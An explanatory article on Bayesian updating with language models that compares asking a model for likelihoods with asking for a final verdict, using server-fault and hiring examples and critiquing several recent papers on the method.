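# Asking Language Models for Likelihoods Instead of Verdicts in Bayesian Updating

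## Likelihoods, verdicts and Bayes' rule

Bayesian updating uses Bayes' rule to revise probabilities when new evidence arrives. Doctors use it to interpret test results, and engineers can use it to trace faults. People have recently begun to ask large language models to make such judgments too. These are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and they can answer questions in ordinary prose.

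A user can ask a language model how probable an explanation is given the evidence, or ask how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true and then apply Bayes' rule outside the model. The second approach is older than language models. In *Probabilistic information processing systems*, Edwards, Phillips and colleagues (1968) described a design in which people estimated how strongly each piece of data favoured one hypothesis over another, and a computer combined the estimates by Bayes' rule. The design was meant to correct a known weakness of people who combine evidence in their heads, who tend to revise their opinions less than the rule prescribes. In the newer version, a language model supplies the estimates that used to come from people.

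### The terms and the rule

A *hypothesis state* is one of a set of mutually exclusive possibilities about what is true, such as "configuration error" and "hardware fault" for a server that has stopped working. The usual calculation also assumes that the set is complete, so that exactly one state holds. An *evidence item* is one observation that bears on which state is true: a log line, a document, a test result. With h for a state and e for an evidence item, and with the vertical bar read as "given", the rule connects three quantities:

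- The *prior*, P(h), is the probability of the state before anyone considers the evidence at hand.
- The *likelihood*, P(e | h), is the probability of the observed evidence if the state is true.
- The *posterior*, P(h | e), is the probability of the state after taking the evidence into account.

In everyday English "likelihood" and "probability" are synonyms, so the technical term "likelihood" is easy to misread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the statisticians' choice of word "unfortunate, but now unavoidable". A likelihood is the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis. A hypothesis has a likelihood only in the sense that it predicts the evidence well or badly.

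Bayes' rule in its ordinary form is

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

where P(e) is the overall probability of the evidence, whichever state is true. Nobody has to estimate P(e) separately, because it equals the sum of P(e | h) × P(h) over all the states. In practice, then, one multiplies each state's prior by its likelihood and divides each product by the total of the products.

When the question is how two states compare, P(e) drops out altogether. The ratio of their probabilities is the *odds*, and the rule becomes: posterior odds equal prior odds times the *likelihood ratio*, which is the likelihood under one state divided by the likelihood under the other. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives the log-odds form:

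log [P(h₁ | e) / P(h₂ | e)] = log [P(h₁) / P(h₂)] + log [P(e | h₁) / P(e | h₂)]

The last term is the *weight of evidence*. A positive weight favours h₁, a negative weight favours h₂, and a weight of zero favours neither. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an entry in an online collection of mathematical explanations, recommends this form partly because it is efficient over long runs of updates, but mainly because it gives a better feel for how strong a piece of evidence is.

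### A server failure

Suppose that a company's records show that 80% of its server failures come from configuration errors and 20% from hardware faults. A certain log line appears in 10% of the configuration failures and 60% of the hardware failures. A server fails, and its log contains the line. Counting a thousand typical failures shows what follows:

| Cause | Log line present | Log line absent | Total |
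|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration error | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Hardware fault | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The failed server is one of the 200 in the "present" column, and 120 of those are hardware faults, so the posterior for a hardware fault is 120/200, or 0.6. In the formula, multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for a hardware fault and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for a configuration error, so the posterior is again 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 0.6.

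The prior odds of a hardware fault are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The log line has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.1, or 6, so the posterior odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is again a probability of 0.6. In base-2 logarithms, the prior contributes −2 and the log line adds about 2.585 in favour of a hardware fault, which gives posterior log odds of about 0.585.

A second item of evidence is handled the same way, using the first posterior as the new prior. If a disk-latency warning appears in 15% of configuration failures and 45% of hardware failures, its likelihood ratio is 3. The odds of a hardware fault then rise from 1.5 to 4.5, which is a probability of about 0.82. This step assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that once the true cause is known, seeing the log line doesn't change the probability of the warning. If one faulty disk controller tends to produce both messages together, multiplying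 the two ratios counts part of the evidence twice.

The table also shows why likelihoods across states need not sum to one. Each likelihood is a fraction of a row. In the hardware row, the line is present in 60% of cases and absent in 40%, which must add up to 100%. But 0.1 and 0.6 come from different rows, so they can have any sum, here 0.7. When the evidence is likely under almost every state, the sum can be well above one. Arbital's *Likelihood function* gives the example of the sun having risen this morning, which is very likely under nearly any hypothesis.

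Rescaling likelihoods to sum to one gives the probabilities of the causes only if the causes are equally common to begin with. For the server, it would give 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, for a hardware fault. Halpern and Pucella (2014), in *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods*, illustrate the problem with two coins, one double-headed and one fair. Someone picks a coin out of sight, tosses it and gets heads. The likelihoods are 1 and 1/2, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. But an observer with no prior can draw no conclusion about which coin it was, even after a hundred heads in a row. If the person picks the double-headed coin only one time in a hundred, its probability after a single head is about 2%, not 2/3.

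The posterior depends only on the prior and the ratio of the likelihoods. Dividing both server likelihoods by a hundred, to 0.001 and 0.006, shrinks the products to 0.0008 and 0.0012 but leaves the posterior at 0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* says that likelihood ratios "carry the full import of the evidence". The exact text of a log line, with its timestamp and process number, is extremely improbable whatever the cause, but this doesn't affect the posterior as long as the incidental details are equally improbable under each state. For the same reason, a model still yields the correct posterior if all its likelihoods are twice as high as they should be, but not if it overstates only the likelihood for hardware faults.

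The absolute size of the likelihoods still matters in one way, because low likelihoods under every listed state can indicate that the list is incomplete. If engineers would expect any ordinary failure to leave a fairly common kind of message, but the message they find has a likelihood of 0.001 under one cause and 0.006 under the other, the real cause may be something else, such as a power cut in the building. Bayes' rule alone would not reveal this, because it divides all the probability among the listed states, and it would still return 0.6 for a hardware fault.

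### Two requests to a language model

The answer that a model gives to the direct question, whether as a label, a score or a posterior probability, is its *final verdict*. For the server, the two kinds of request might look like this:

| | Request for a verdict | Request for likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "A server has failed, through either a configuration error or a hardware fault. Its log contains the line 'write timeout on disk 0'. What is the probability that the cause is a hardware fault?" | "Suppose that a hardware fault has made a server fail. What is the probability that its log contains the line 'write timeout on disk 0'?" A second prompt puts the same question about a configuration error. |
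| Correct answer in the example | 0.6 | 0.6 for a hardware fault, 0.1 for a configuration error |
| What the number is about | The cause of this failure | The logs that failures with a given cause leave behind |

The value 0.6 appears in both columns by coincidence, and with a different prior it would not. At a second company, where hardware faults make up only 5% of failures, the likelihoods are still 0.6 and 0.1, but the same log line gives a posterior of 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.095), or 0.24. The verdict prompt in the table does not mention how common hardware faults are, so the model has to supply its own prior, and a reader cannot tell from the number it returns which prior it used.

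The two quantities can differ much more in real data. In the United States in 2000, people aged 75 or over accounted for 57% of all deaths, while 8.2% of people in that age group died. The first figure is the probability of being old given death, and the second is the probability of death given old age. They differ because the first is calculated over everyone who died and the second over everyone in the age group. A drug-testing example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem* shows how misleading it can be to confuse the two. In a population where 3% of people use heroin, a test correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of non-users. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, the likelihood of that result for a user is 0.95, but the posterior probability that this person uses heroin is only 0.227.

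One reason to ask for likelihoods is that, according to the encyclopedia's main entry, they are typically easier to determine and less subjective than posteriors. People who disagree about the prior can still agree on how well a hypothesis predicts the data, so the two companies above could share one set of likelihoods and each apply its own failure records. *Bayesian Orchestration of Multi-LLM Agents for Cost-Aware Sequential Decision-Making* (Amin, 2026) applies this reasoning to screening job applicants, treating several language models as approximate sources of likelihoods and supplying the prior explicitly. *Position* (2026), a paper on systems that coordinate several models and tools, argues more generally that a language model need not be Bayesian itself, provided that the system around it makes decisions consistent with Bayesian reasoning.

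Models' poor arithmetic is now a weaker reason to ask them for likelihoods instead of verdicts. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a prior, a full set of probability distributions and a series of experimental results about invented proteins, and asked for the posterior. Models that answered immediately were far off after a few experiments. Recent models that could first reason at length were close to exact in the simpler version of the task. But the prompts contained everything needed for the calculation. An engineer with a log line usually doesn't have those probabilities, so someone or something must still judge how often a hardware fault would produce the line.

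### Written answers and token probabilities

Either request can produce a number in two ways. In the simpler one, the model writes a figure such as "0.6" or "60%", and the user takes it at face value. Researchers often call this figure a verbalised probability.

The other route uses the model's token probabilities. A *token* is the unit in which a language model processes text, such as a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses these probabilities to pick the next token. Some providers let users see them. To get a verdict, one can word the prompt so that the reply must begin with "A" for a configuration error or "B" for a hardware fault, and then compare the probabilities of those two tokens. To get a likelihood, one can put a description of the hardware fault in the prompt,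 follow it with the log line, and multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive token of the line.

A likelihood computed from token probabilities can differ from one the model writes out, even for the same state and evidence. Multiplying token probabilities gives the probability of one exact wording at one point in a text, so a paraphrase of the log line would get a different figure. A written likelihood is for the event the prompt describes, such as the log containing that line. The written number also has its own token probability, which is separate from the likelihood it states. For example, a model that writes "0.6" may have assigned that string a probability of 0.3 and "0.7" nearly as much. A prompt may also ask for a rating of how typical the evidence would be under each state instead of a likelihood, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*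 (Murphy, 2026) does in one comparison.

### The steps of the procedure

The forecasting system in *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of the whole method. Once a search program has gathered a fixed set of documents about a question, the system has a language model judge them one at a time. The steps are the same whether the question is about an election or a broken server.

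1. Fix the states and their priors before looking at the evidence. For the server, the company's records supply 0.8 and 0.2. Chen and colleagues compute the prior from historical data where a reliable series exists. Otherwise they usually ask the model for a base rate in a separate call that contains no evidence, since a prior that already reflected the documents would count them twice.

2. Write a *state description* for each state, the text in the prompt that tells the model what it means for that state to be true. "Hardware fault" leaves open whether a loose cable counts, and the likelihood of a disk timeout may depend on the answer.

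3. Ask for the likelihood of each evidence item under each state. In Chen and colleagues' system, each call contains the forecasting question and a single document, with no view of the other documents or of any running total. When the question has a fixed list of possible answers, the model returns verbal labels for how strongly the document supports each one, and a set conversion turns the labels into numbers.

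4. Combine the likelihoods with the prior by Bayes' rule, outside the model. Because this step is ordinary arithmetic, anyone can delete one document, rerun the sum and see how far the forecast moves. The system also keeps only one document from each group that shares a source, so that two web pages quoting the same report do not count as separate evidence.

5. Test the numbers on cases with known answers. If the model gives the log line a likelihood of 0.6 under a hardware fault, an engineer can pull the logs of past hardware faults and count how many contain it.

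## What a final verdict hides, and what can be recovered from it

The likelihood procedure takes several prompts and a calculation, while a verdict takes one prompt. The extra work is worthwhile only if likelihoods provide something that a verdict does not.

A verdict combines the strength of the evidence with a prior, so the same verdict can result from very different evidence. Suppose a model reads a job applicant's résumé and puts the probability that the applicant is qualified at 0.60. If the model started from a prior of 0.5, the résumé has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and is weak evidence in the applicant's favour. If it started from 0.1, the ratio is 13.5 and the evidence is strong. If it started from 0.9, the ratio is about 0.17 and the résumé counts against the applicant.

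Halpern and Pucella treat evidence as a function from priors to posteriors. Likelihood ratios specify the whole function, while a verdict gives only its output for one prior, which is usually unstated.

Amin uses this point to argue against verdicts in general, with hiring as the main example. A program reads a résumé and may arrange a phone screen, a short preliminary call, before it rejects or interviews the applicant. Amin tries to prove that a model's posterior cannot support three tasks: updating on new evidence, correcting for a different base rate, and deciding whether further evidence is worth gathering. The base-rate proof contains a mistake, and the other two prove less than Amin concludes.

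### When new evidence arrives

Suppose a transcript of the phone screen arrives after the model has given its verdict on the résumé. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio of the transcript given the résumé. The verdict on the résumé contains no information about transcripts. Amin concludes that no one can compute the new posterior from the old verdict and the transcript without asking the model about both documents together.

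This is true, but the likelihood of the résumé contains no information about transcripts either. When the transcript arrives, Amin's own method also queries the model again, to ask how well the transcript fits each state. The two approaches differ in whether the model reads the transcript alone or rereads the résumé with it.

Amin objects that a joint verdict on both documents hides how much each one contributed. But a user who has also kept the verdict on the résumé alone can work this out by dividing the odds. If the probability was 0.25 after the résumé and is 0.50 after both documents, the odds rose from 1/3 to 1, so the transcript has a likelihood ratio of 3 given the résumé. The prior cancels in the division if the model used the same prior both times.

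Amin also objects that prompts grow longer as documents accumulate. With five documents, asking for a new verdict after each arrival makes the model read 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 documents. Asking for each document's likelihood under each state in a separate call takes 10 readings with two states, but 20 with the four candidate levels in Amin's system. Someone who needs only the final answer can ask for one verdict at the end, which takes 5 readings.

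A more practical worry is that a model may lose track of earlier evidence when it rereads everything. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) studied this in *BED-LLM* with 20 Questions, a game in which a player identifies a hidden target by asking yes-or-no questions. Their system has the model propose possible targets, checks each one against every earlier answer and discards the inconsistent ones. When they removed the check and relied on whatever the model proposed after reading the history, GPT-4o's success rate at finding animals fell from 93% to 25%. Newer models do better. Filbry and colleagues found that in a version of the same game, Gemma-4-31B kept its beliefs mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions when it could reason at length before answering.

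### When the base rate is different

Amin's second argument is that a model's hidden prior may be wrong for the task. Amin suggests that online discussions of hiring mention good and bad candidates about equally often, so a model that learned from them may start with a prior near 0.5. Amin puts the real share of qualified applicants at 5–10%. On a borderline résumé, the model might then return 0.60 when the correct answer is 0.15.

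The argument that nobody can repair such a verdict has four steps:

1. The verdict is proportional to the likelihood times the model's own prior.
2. To use a different prior, one must first extract the likelihood from the verdict.
3. The extraction requires P(e), the overall probability of the evidence, but P(e) depends on the very likelihoods that one is trying to extract.
4. Someone who knew the model's prior could recover the ratios between likelihoods, but Amin holds that ratios are not enough, because posteriors must sum to one.

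The fourth step is wrong. Ratios are enough, as the server example showed, because dividing each product by the total makes the posteriors sum to one. Amin relies on this fact later in the same paper, in a defence of 0–10 ratings on the ground that Bayes' rule needs likelihoods only up to a constant factor. The correction for a new prior is

new P(h | e) ∝ old P(h | e) × new P(h) / old P(h)

where "∝" means "is proportional to". One calculates the right-hand side for every state and then divides each result by their sum.

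In Amin's example, the old prior is 0.5 and the new prior is 0.1. The formula gives 0.60 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.12 for the qualified state and 0.40 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.72 for the unqualified state, so the new posterior is 0.12/0.84, or about 0.14. The odds form gives the same result. A verdict of 0.60 under an even prior implies a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and multiplying that by the new prior odds of 1/9 gives posterior odds of 1/6, or a probability of about 0.14. The calculation uses only the verdict and the two priors, and its result is close to the 0.15 that Amin gives as correct.

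The method is well established. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) uses it for classifiers trained on a different mix of classes from the real population, and credits a 2001 paper by Elkan with an equivalent method and a formal derivation. Astronomers use it to look for quasars, which are far rarer than stars. *Finding rare objects and building pure samples* (2008) trains a classifier on roughly equal numbers of each class, then divides its output by the training fractions and multiplies by realistic ones. *Posterior Adaptation With New Priors* (2020) applies the correction to classifiers that output posteriors directly, without providing likelihoods, a situation that is hopeless according to Amin's theorem.

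The correction assumes that P(e | h) is the same in the old and new settings, which is the starting point of the derivation in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021). For hiring, this means that qualified applicants write the same kinds of résumés at both companies, and that unqualified applicants do too. Reusing a likelihood from one company at another requires the same assumption, so the assumption favors neither approach.

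Rounding can also distort the corrected posterior when a verdict is extreme. Under an even prior, verdicts of 0.99 and 0.999 imply likelihood ratios of 99 and 999. If the correct prior is one in a thousand, the corrected posteriors are about 0.09 and 0.50. A verdict of exactly 1 implies an infinite ratio, so the posterior stays at 1 under any prior above zero.

### The unstated prior

The formula divides by the old prior, so it cannot be used without knowing that prior. This part of Amin's argument still holds. The 0.5 in the hiring example is a guess about what a model absorbs from the internet, and Amin does not measure it. If the hidden prior was 0.3, the corrected posterior is 0.28 instead of 0.14. If it was 0.1, the verdict of 0.60 needs no correction.

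A prompt can state the prior, but the model may not use it properly. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a paper on automated scientific research, gives an example in which a model first expressed a strong belief in a hypothesis and was then given experimental evidence. Its verdict fell to 0.51, whereas a Bayesian calculation that combined the earlier belief with the evidence gave 0.74. One example cannot show how common this is, but it shows why a stated prior is not necessarily the prior behind the answer. Suppose a prompt gives a prior of 0.1, but the model answers 0.60 as if the prior were 0.5. A user who assumes the model used the stated prior will infer a likelihood ratio of 13.5, when the true figure is 1.5.

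Another remedy is to ask the model for its prior in a separate chat that contains no evidence. But the prior may change from one chat to the next. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film reaching a certain review score, and checked whether the answers followed basic rules of probability. One rule is that an event cannot be less probable than a narrower event it includes. When they asked each question in its own chat, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked all the questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma-4-31B's in only one of 30.

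It is therefore safer to ask for the prior first and then show the evidence in the same chat. The same problem could affect likelihoods, since people often ask for those in separate calls.

A third remedy avoids the model's own prior. *Position* describes a system that collects a language model's past answers along with the true outcomes, and fits a statistical model that converts each answer into a probability. The prior behind that probability is the frequency of the outcome among the past cases, which anyone can count. Amin objects that this calibration requires known outcomes, and that an employer could get unbiased ones only by interviewing applicants at random. This is a real drawback, but checking whether a model's likelihoods are accurate also requires known outcomes.

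### Combining several verdicts

Even a known prior causes errors if people treat verdicts as likelihoods. Suppose that 10% of applicants are qualified and that two independent items of evidence, a work sample and a reference, each have a likelihood ratio of 3 in an applicant's favour. The prior odds are 1/9. Someone asks a model about each item separately, and the model uses the correct prior and reasons perfectly. Each verdict then has odds of 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, which is a probability of 0.25. The table compares four ways of combining the evidence:

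| Method | Calculation | Probability of being qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Apply Bayes' rule to the likelihood ratios | 1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1 | 0.50 |
| Average the two verdicts | (0.25 + 0.25) / 2 | 0.25 |
| Multiply the odds of the two verdicts | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | 0.10 |
| Multiply the odds of the verdicts and divide by the prior odds | (1/3 × 1/3) / (1/9) = 1 | 0.50 |

Averaging fails because it doesn't accumulate evidence. Ten favourable items of the same strength would still average 0.25. Averaging makes sense for repeated answers about the same evidence, where the aim is to smooth out random variation.

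Multiplying the odds fails because each verdict already includes the prior, so the product counts it twice. In this example the extra prior exactly cancels the evidence, and the result is the 10% that the employer started with. Each further item with a ratio of 3 lowers the result, even though it favors the applicant. With a third such item, the correct probability rises to 0.75, but the product of the three verdicts' odds is 1/27, a probability of about 0.04.

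The correct formula divides out the surplus copies of the prior. For n items,

P(h | e₁, …, eₙ) ∝ P(h | e₁) × … × P(h | eₙ) / P(h)ⁿ⁻¹

on the assumption that the items are conditionally independent. With an even prior between two states, the prior odds are 1 and the division changes nothing, so someone who tests a system on equal numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants will not notice that the division is missing. The error appears when the system meets a real pool in which most applicants are unqualified.

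*Position* applies the same correction one step at a time, in a system where several models predict whether code will pass its tests. The system divides each new verdict by the prior to get an approximate likelihood, then multiplies its running belief by that likelihood. In the hiring example, a verdict of 0.25 under a prior of 0.1 gives factors of 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 for "qualified" and 0.75/0.9 ≈ 0.83 for "unqualified". Their ratio, 3, is the item's likelihood ratio. The running probability rises from 0.10 to 0.25 after one item and to 0.50 after two.

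### Whether further evidence is worth its cost

Amin's third argument is about evidence that nobody has gathered yet. The value of information is the expected cost of the best action now, minus the expected cost of the best action after seeing the new evidence. The evidence is worth paying for if this value exceeds its price.

In Amin's figures, a wasted interview costs $2,500, rejecting a qualified applicant costs $40,000 and a phone screen costs $150. Suppose an applicant has a 0.1 probability of being qualified. The expected cost is 0.9 × $2,500 = $2,250 for an immediate interview and 0.1 × $40,000 = $4,000 for an immediate rejection, so the employer should interview. Now suppose a phone screen has a 26% chance of going well. If it goes well, the probability of being qualified rises to about 0.31, and an interview is better. If it goes badly, the probability falls to about 0.03, and rejection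 is better. Averaged over both outcomes, the expected loss is about $450 on wasted interviews and $800 on missed hires, or $1,250 in total. This is $1,000 less than the expected cost of interviewing immediately, so the $150 screen is worthwhile.

Amin argues that verdicts cannot support this calculation, in three steps:

1. The calculation needs the probability of each possible outcome of the screen, which depends on how often qualified and unqualified applicants do well.
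2. It also needs the posterior that would follow each outcome, which depends on the same likelihoods.
3. Nobody can ask the model for that posterior directly, because the screen has not happened and there is no transcript to show.

The third step is mistaken, because a prompt can describe a hypothetical result. A user can ask, "If the phone screen goes well, how probable is it that the applicant is qualified?" The user can also ask how probable a good screen is, given the résumé. Questions like these can supply all three numbers used in the example above (0.26, 0.31 and 0.03) without asking for a likelihood for either state. The answers should also agree with the current verdict, and here they do, since 0.26 × 0.31 + 0.74 × 0.03 is about 0.10. If the average were far from 0.10, the answers would be inconsistent and the calculated value of the screen would be unreliable.

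*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses hypothetical evidence to decide when a software assistant should ask its user a question. The system adds an imagined question and answer to the conversation, asks the model for new probabilities, and calculates how much better its decision would be. It is partly a likelihood method, because it estimates the chance of each answer by having the model predict what the user would say under each hypothesis. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, it matched or beat the best tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. Those alternatives asked a fixed number of questions or stopped at a chosen level of confidence, so the experiment shows that re-asking for verdicts can work but doesn't compare it with Bayes' rule. The system also asked too many questions when the penalty for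 each one was high. At the highest penalty in one version of 20 Questions, it scored −0.96, while a policy of asking nothing scored 0.

Choudhury and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly. Their main system chooses questions in 20 Questions by predicting the answer under each hypothesis. In a variant that used the verdict approach, the model predicted the answer from the conversation so far, then produced beliefs about the target given each possible answer. Across six models and three sets of 100 targets, the variant found fewer targets in all 18 comparisons. With GPT-4o, the variant found 70% of the animals and 26% of a set of assorted things, while the main system found 93% and 64%.

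Their explanation is that a model expresses uncertainty better over a small, simple set of options. In 20 Questions the answers are "yes" and "no", while the target could be almost anything, so answers are easier to predict than targets. They would favour the verdict approach where the evidence is more complex than the hypotheses. Amin's hiring problem fits that description, with four possible states and free-text evidence.

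### Evidence that has to be read together

A single verdict on all the evidence also has an advantage, because the model can take into account how the items bear on one another. In the server example, the disk-latency warning has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a hardware fault. Suppose the warning appeared at 2 a.m., and a maintenance calendar shows that a heavy backup starts at 2 a.m. every night. The calendar alone is not evidence about the cause of the failure, so its ratio is 1. Multiplying the two separate ratios gives 3, which raises the probability of a hardware fault from 0.2 to about 0.43. But the backup would have slowed the disk whatever was wrong with the server, so the true joint ratio is close to 1 and the probability should stay near 0.2. A model that reads both documents together can account for this, but one that rates them separately can't unless the prompt for the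 warning also includes the calendar.

Murphy describes a forecasting case of this kind, about whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. In one run, the model found that the US president had ordered the new name and that Google Maps had adopted it, and it raised its forecast to 0.65. The forecast stayed there through several inconclusive searches. In its final reading, without any new search result, the model connected two details it had already seen: the address of the map image looked like that of an old static page, and the site used its own map images, which somebody would have to edit by hand. The model lowered its forecast to 0.28, and the site did not make the change in time. Four other runs did not make this connection, and the average of all five forecasts was 0.57.

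Murphy chose this case as an illustration, and a likelihood prompt about the static images might have led to the same conclusion. Verdicts also did better in a broader test of 80 forecasting questions, where the model's own updating scored 70.38 out of 100 for accuracy and the best of eight likelihood-based versions scored 65.73. Missed connections between items probably don't explain the whole gap, because several of the eight versions showed the model the earlier evidence while it judged each new item. All eight also used ratings from 0 to 10 instead of actual likelihoods, which may have made them less accurate.

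## Defining the hypotheses and writing their descriptions

In a likelihood prompt, the state description specifies what the model must assume, for example that a "hardware fault" can be a loose cable. Prompts that ask for a verdict often contain a *scoring rubric*, which looks similar but explains how to turn evidence into a grade. Researchers call a language model that grades texts this way a *judge*. The table compares a state description and a rubric for a résumé with a computer science degree, three years as a software developer and a one-year employment gap.

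| | Scoring rubric | State description |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | "Give 8–10 if the résumé shows a relevant degree and at least two years' experience, 4–7 if it shows only one of these, and 0–3 if it shows neither." | "Assume that this applicant can build and test an ordinary software feature without close supervision." |
| The model's task | Compare the résumé with the criteria and choose a grade | Estimate how often such a person would have a résumé like this one |
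| Result for this résumé | 8–10 | A likelihood, which means little until the model has answered the same question about applicants who lack the ability |
| What counts as an error | A grade that does not follow from the criteria | A number that differs from the real frequency |

A résumé can earn a high grade and still be weak evidence. A degree and three years' experience earn a grade of 8–10 even if most applicants who can't do the job also have them. In that case, the two likelihoods are close and the likelihood ratio is near 1.

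### Amin's four hiring states

Amin's screening experiment uses both kinds of prompt. The baseline asks GPT-4o to rate a résumé from 0 to 10, where 10 means a strong hire and 0 a clear reject. The likelihood version has the model assume that the applicant belongs to one of four quality levels, and then rate how typical the résumé is of that level. In paraphrase, the levels are:

| State | Description in the prompt | Prior |
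|---|---|---|
| Clear reject | No relevant degree, or less than a year of relevant experience, or serious warning signs such as long unexplained gaps | 65% |
| Phone screen | Some relevant experience, but with gaps or doubts that need checking, such as a career change or unclear technical depth | 25% |
| Interview | A relevant degree, at least two years in the industry and demonstrated competence | 8% |
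| Strong hire | A degree from an elite programme, or five or more years at major companies, or both, along with rare skills, publications or leadership | 2% |

Amin names the states after decisions, but a decision depends on more than the applicant. If a phone screen cost more than an interview, no sensible employer would use one, so there would be no "phone screen" candidates, even though the applicants themselves would be the same.

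The "phone screen" state also describes the reader's uncertainty. An applicant's technical depth is "unclear" only until somebody asks about it, but a hypothesis state has to stay fixed while evidence comes in. This makes Amin's accuracy measure odd, because it counts a phone screen as the correct action for an applicant known to be in the "phone screen" state, although someone who already knew the state would learn nothing from the call.

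The same confusion appears in the results. Of the 273 applicants whom the system sent to a phone screen, Amin classes 142 as true "interview" candidates with ambiguous résumés. But the descriptions define a "phone screen" candidate as someone with an ambiguous résumé. The count of 142 is also hard to reconcile with the prior, which implies only about 80 "interview" candidates in a sample of 1,000 résumés.

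Verdict words such as "reject", "strong" and "borderline" can also lead the model to judge the evidence instead of predicting it. Suppose 30% of applicants who can't do the job send in a polished résumé because somebody helped them write it. The correct likelihood of a polished résumé for such an applicant is 0.3. A model told to assume that the applicant is a "clear reject" may give a much lower number, because it wouldn't reject a polished résumé.

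### Descriptions that list evidence

All four descriptions consist mostly of things that a résumé shows, so the model can rate how typical a résumé is by checking it against the features listed in each description. A résumé with no degree and six months' experience is typical of a "clear reject" because the description mentions those features. This rating doesn't require any information about the résumés that weak programmers tend to write.

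This defeats the purpose of the calculation, because if the contents of a résumé define the state, reading the résumé reveals the state and leaves nothing to infer. An outstanding programmer who is self-taught and new to the industry is a "clear reject" by definition, so the system cannot detect that rejecting this person was a mistake. Amin also uses these states to rate notes from phone screens, but a list of degrees and years of experience is only a weak guide to how someone would answer a technical question.

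Amin's test could not have exposed the problem, because the test résumés came from much the same list. For each of 1,000 imaginary applicants, Amin drew a state at random and then drew features to match it, and GPT-4o wrote a résumé from those features. Clear rejects had 0–2 years of experience and strong hires had 5–15. 5% of clear rejects had attended an elite university, compared with 80% of strong hires.

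To validate the labels, Amin asked three recruiters to sort 100 of the résumés using the same definitions, and the majority's choice matched the intended state for 89. This is good evidence that people can apply the definitions to a résumé, but testing whether the definitions pick out good engineers would require records of how people performed at work.

Listing evidence in a description can also make a model look biased when it is following instructions. Amin reports that GPT-4o scored applicants from Ivy League universities 1.8 points higher than applicants from state universities with identical experience and skills, and attributes the gap to model bias. But the prompt lists an elite degree as a mark of a strong hire, so at least part of the gap may come from the description.

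### Describing the ability instead

A better description would say what the applicant can do and leave the model to work out what the résumé would look like. The "interview" state might become:

"Assume that this person, after three months in the job, could complete 60% to 90% of a mid-level software engineer's ordinary tasks without help. Typical tasks are adding a feature to an existing program, finding the cause of a bug and reviewing a colleague's code. Make no other assumption about the person's education or career."

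This version contains no decision and no résumé features. It applies equally well to a résumé, a phone call or a coding test, and it allows for self-taught programmers. The descriptions for the other levels differ only in their percentages.

The rewrite makes the description harder to apply. Two readers can check whether someone has "at least two years in the industry" and agree on the answer. Amin's three recruiters agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). No résumé states what percentage of tasks its author could complete. Two models may interpret the new description differently, so their likelihoods may differ more.

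It also becomes harder to find out which state each applicant was really in. An employer would need work samples or performance records, and performance records exist only for people it hired. The prior also needs new data, because recruitment records show how many applicants reached an interview, not how many could do the job. Few employers could measure the 60% and 90% boundaries closely.

Finally, the model has to account for everything else that shapes a résumé, such as writing skill, family responsibilities and access to good universities. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* describes a similar difficulty in inferring a language model's abilities from its performance, which requires averaging over other influences, such as the model's sensitivity to the format of a prompt. The less we know about those influences, the less we can infer from the performance. The new description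 also hides any preference for elite degrees in the model's estimates, whereas a reader can see from the original descriptions that the system rewards them.

For hiring, the loss of precision is usually worth accepting, because an employer wants to know about ability. Listing observable features makes sense only when the employer needs to know about the features themselves, for example when a job legally requires a licence.

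### Making the states fit together

Bayes' rule needs states that are mutually exclusive and cover every case. Amin says that the four hiring states meet this requirement, but they do not:

- A recent graduate of an elite programme with eight months' experience and a well-known open-source project fits both "clear reject" and "strong hire".
- A programmer who retrained through a short course and has no relevant degree fits both "clear reject" and "phone screen".
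- An engineer with a relevant degree and seven years at a major company fits both "interview" and "strong hire", because the prompt sets no upper limit on experience for "interview".
- An applicant with a relevant degree, eighteen months' experience and nothing that needs checking fits none of the four.

When two states overlap, the prior tends to determine which one gets the higher posterior. The prior for "interview" is four times the prior for "strong hire", so the experienced engineer is classed as "interview" unless the résumé is more than four times as typical of a strong hire as of an interview candidate. When no state covers a case, as with the power cut in the server example, the posterior doesn't show it. Defining all the states as ranges of a single quantity, as the rewritten description does, prevents both problems as long as the ranges meet without overlapping.

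Amin's prompt may make the overlaps worse. Amin asks about each state separately so that the states do not compete, but the printed template includes all four descriptions. If the model receives the whole list, it can look for the state that fits best, which is the classification Amin wanted to avoid.

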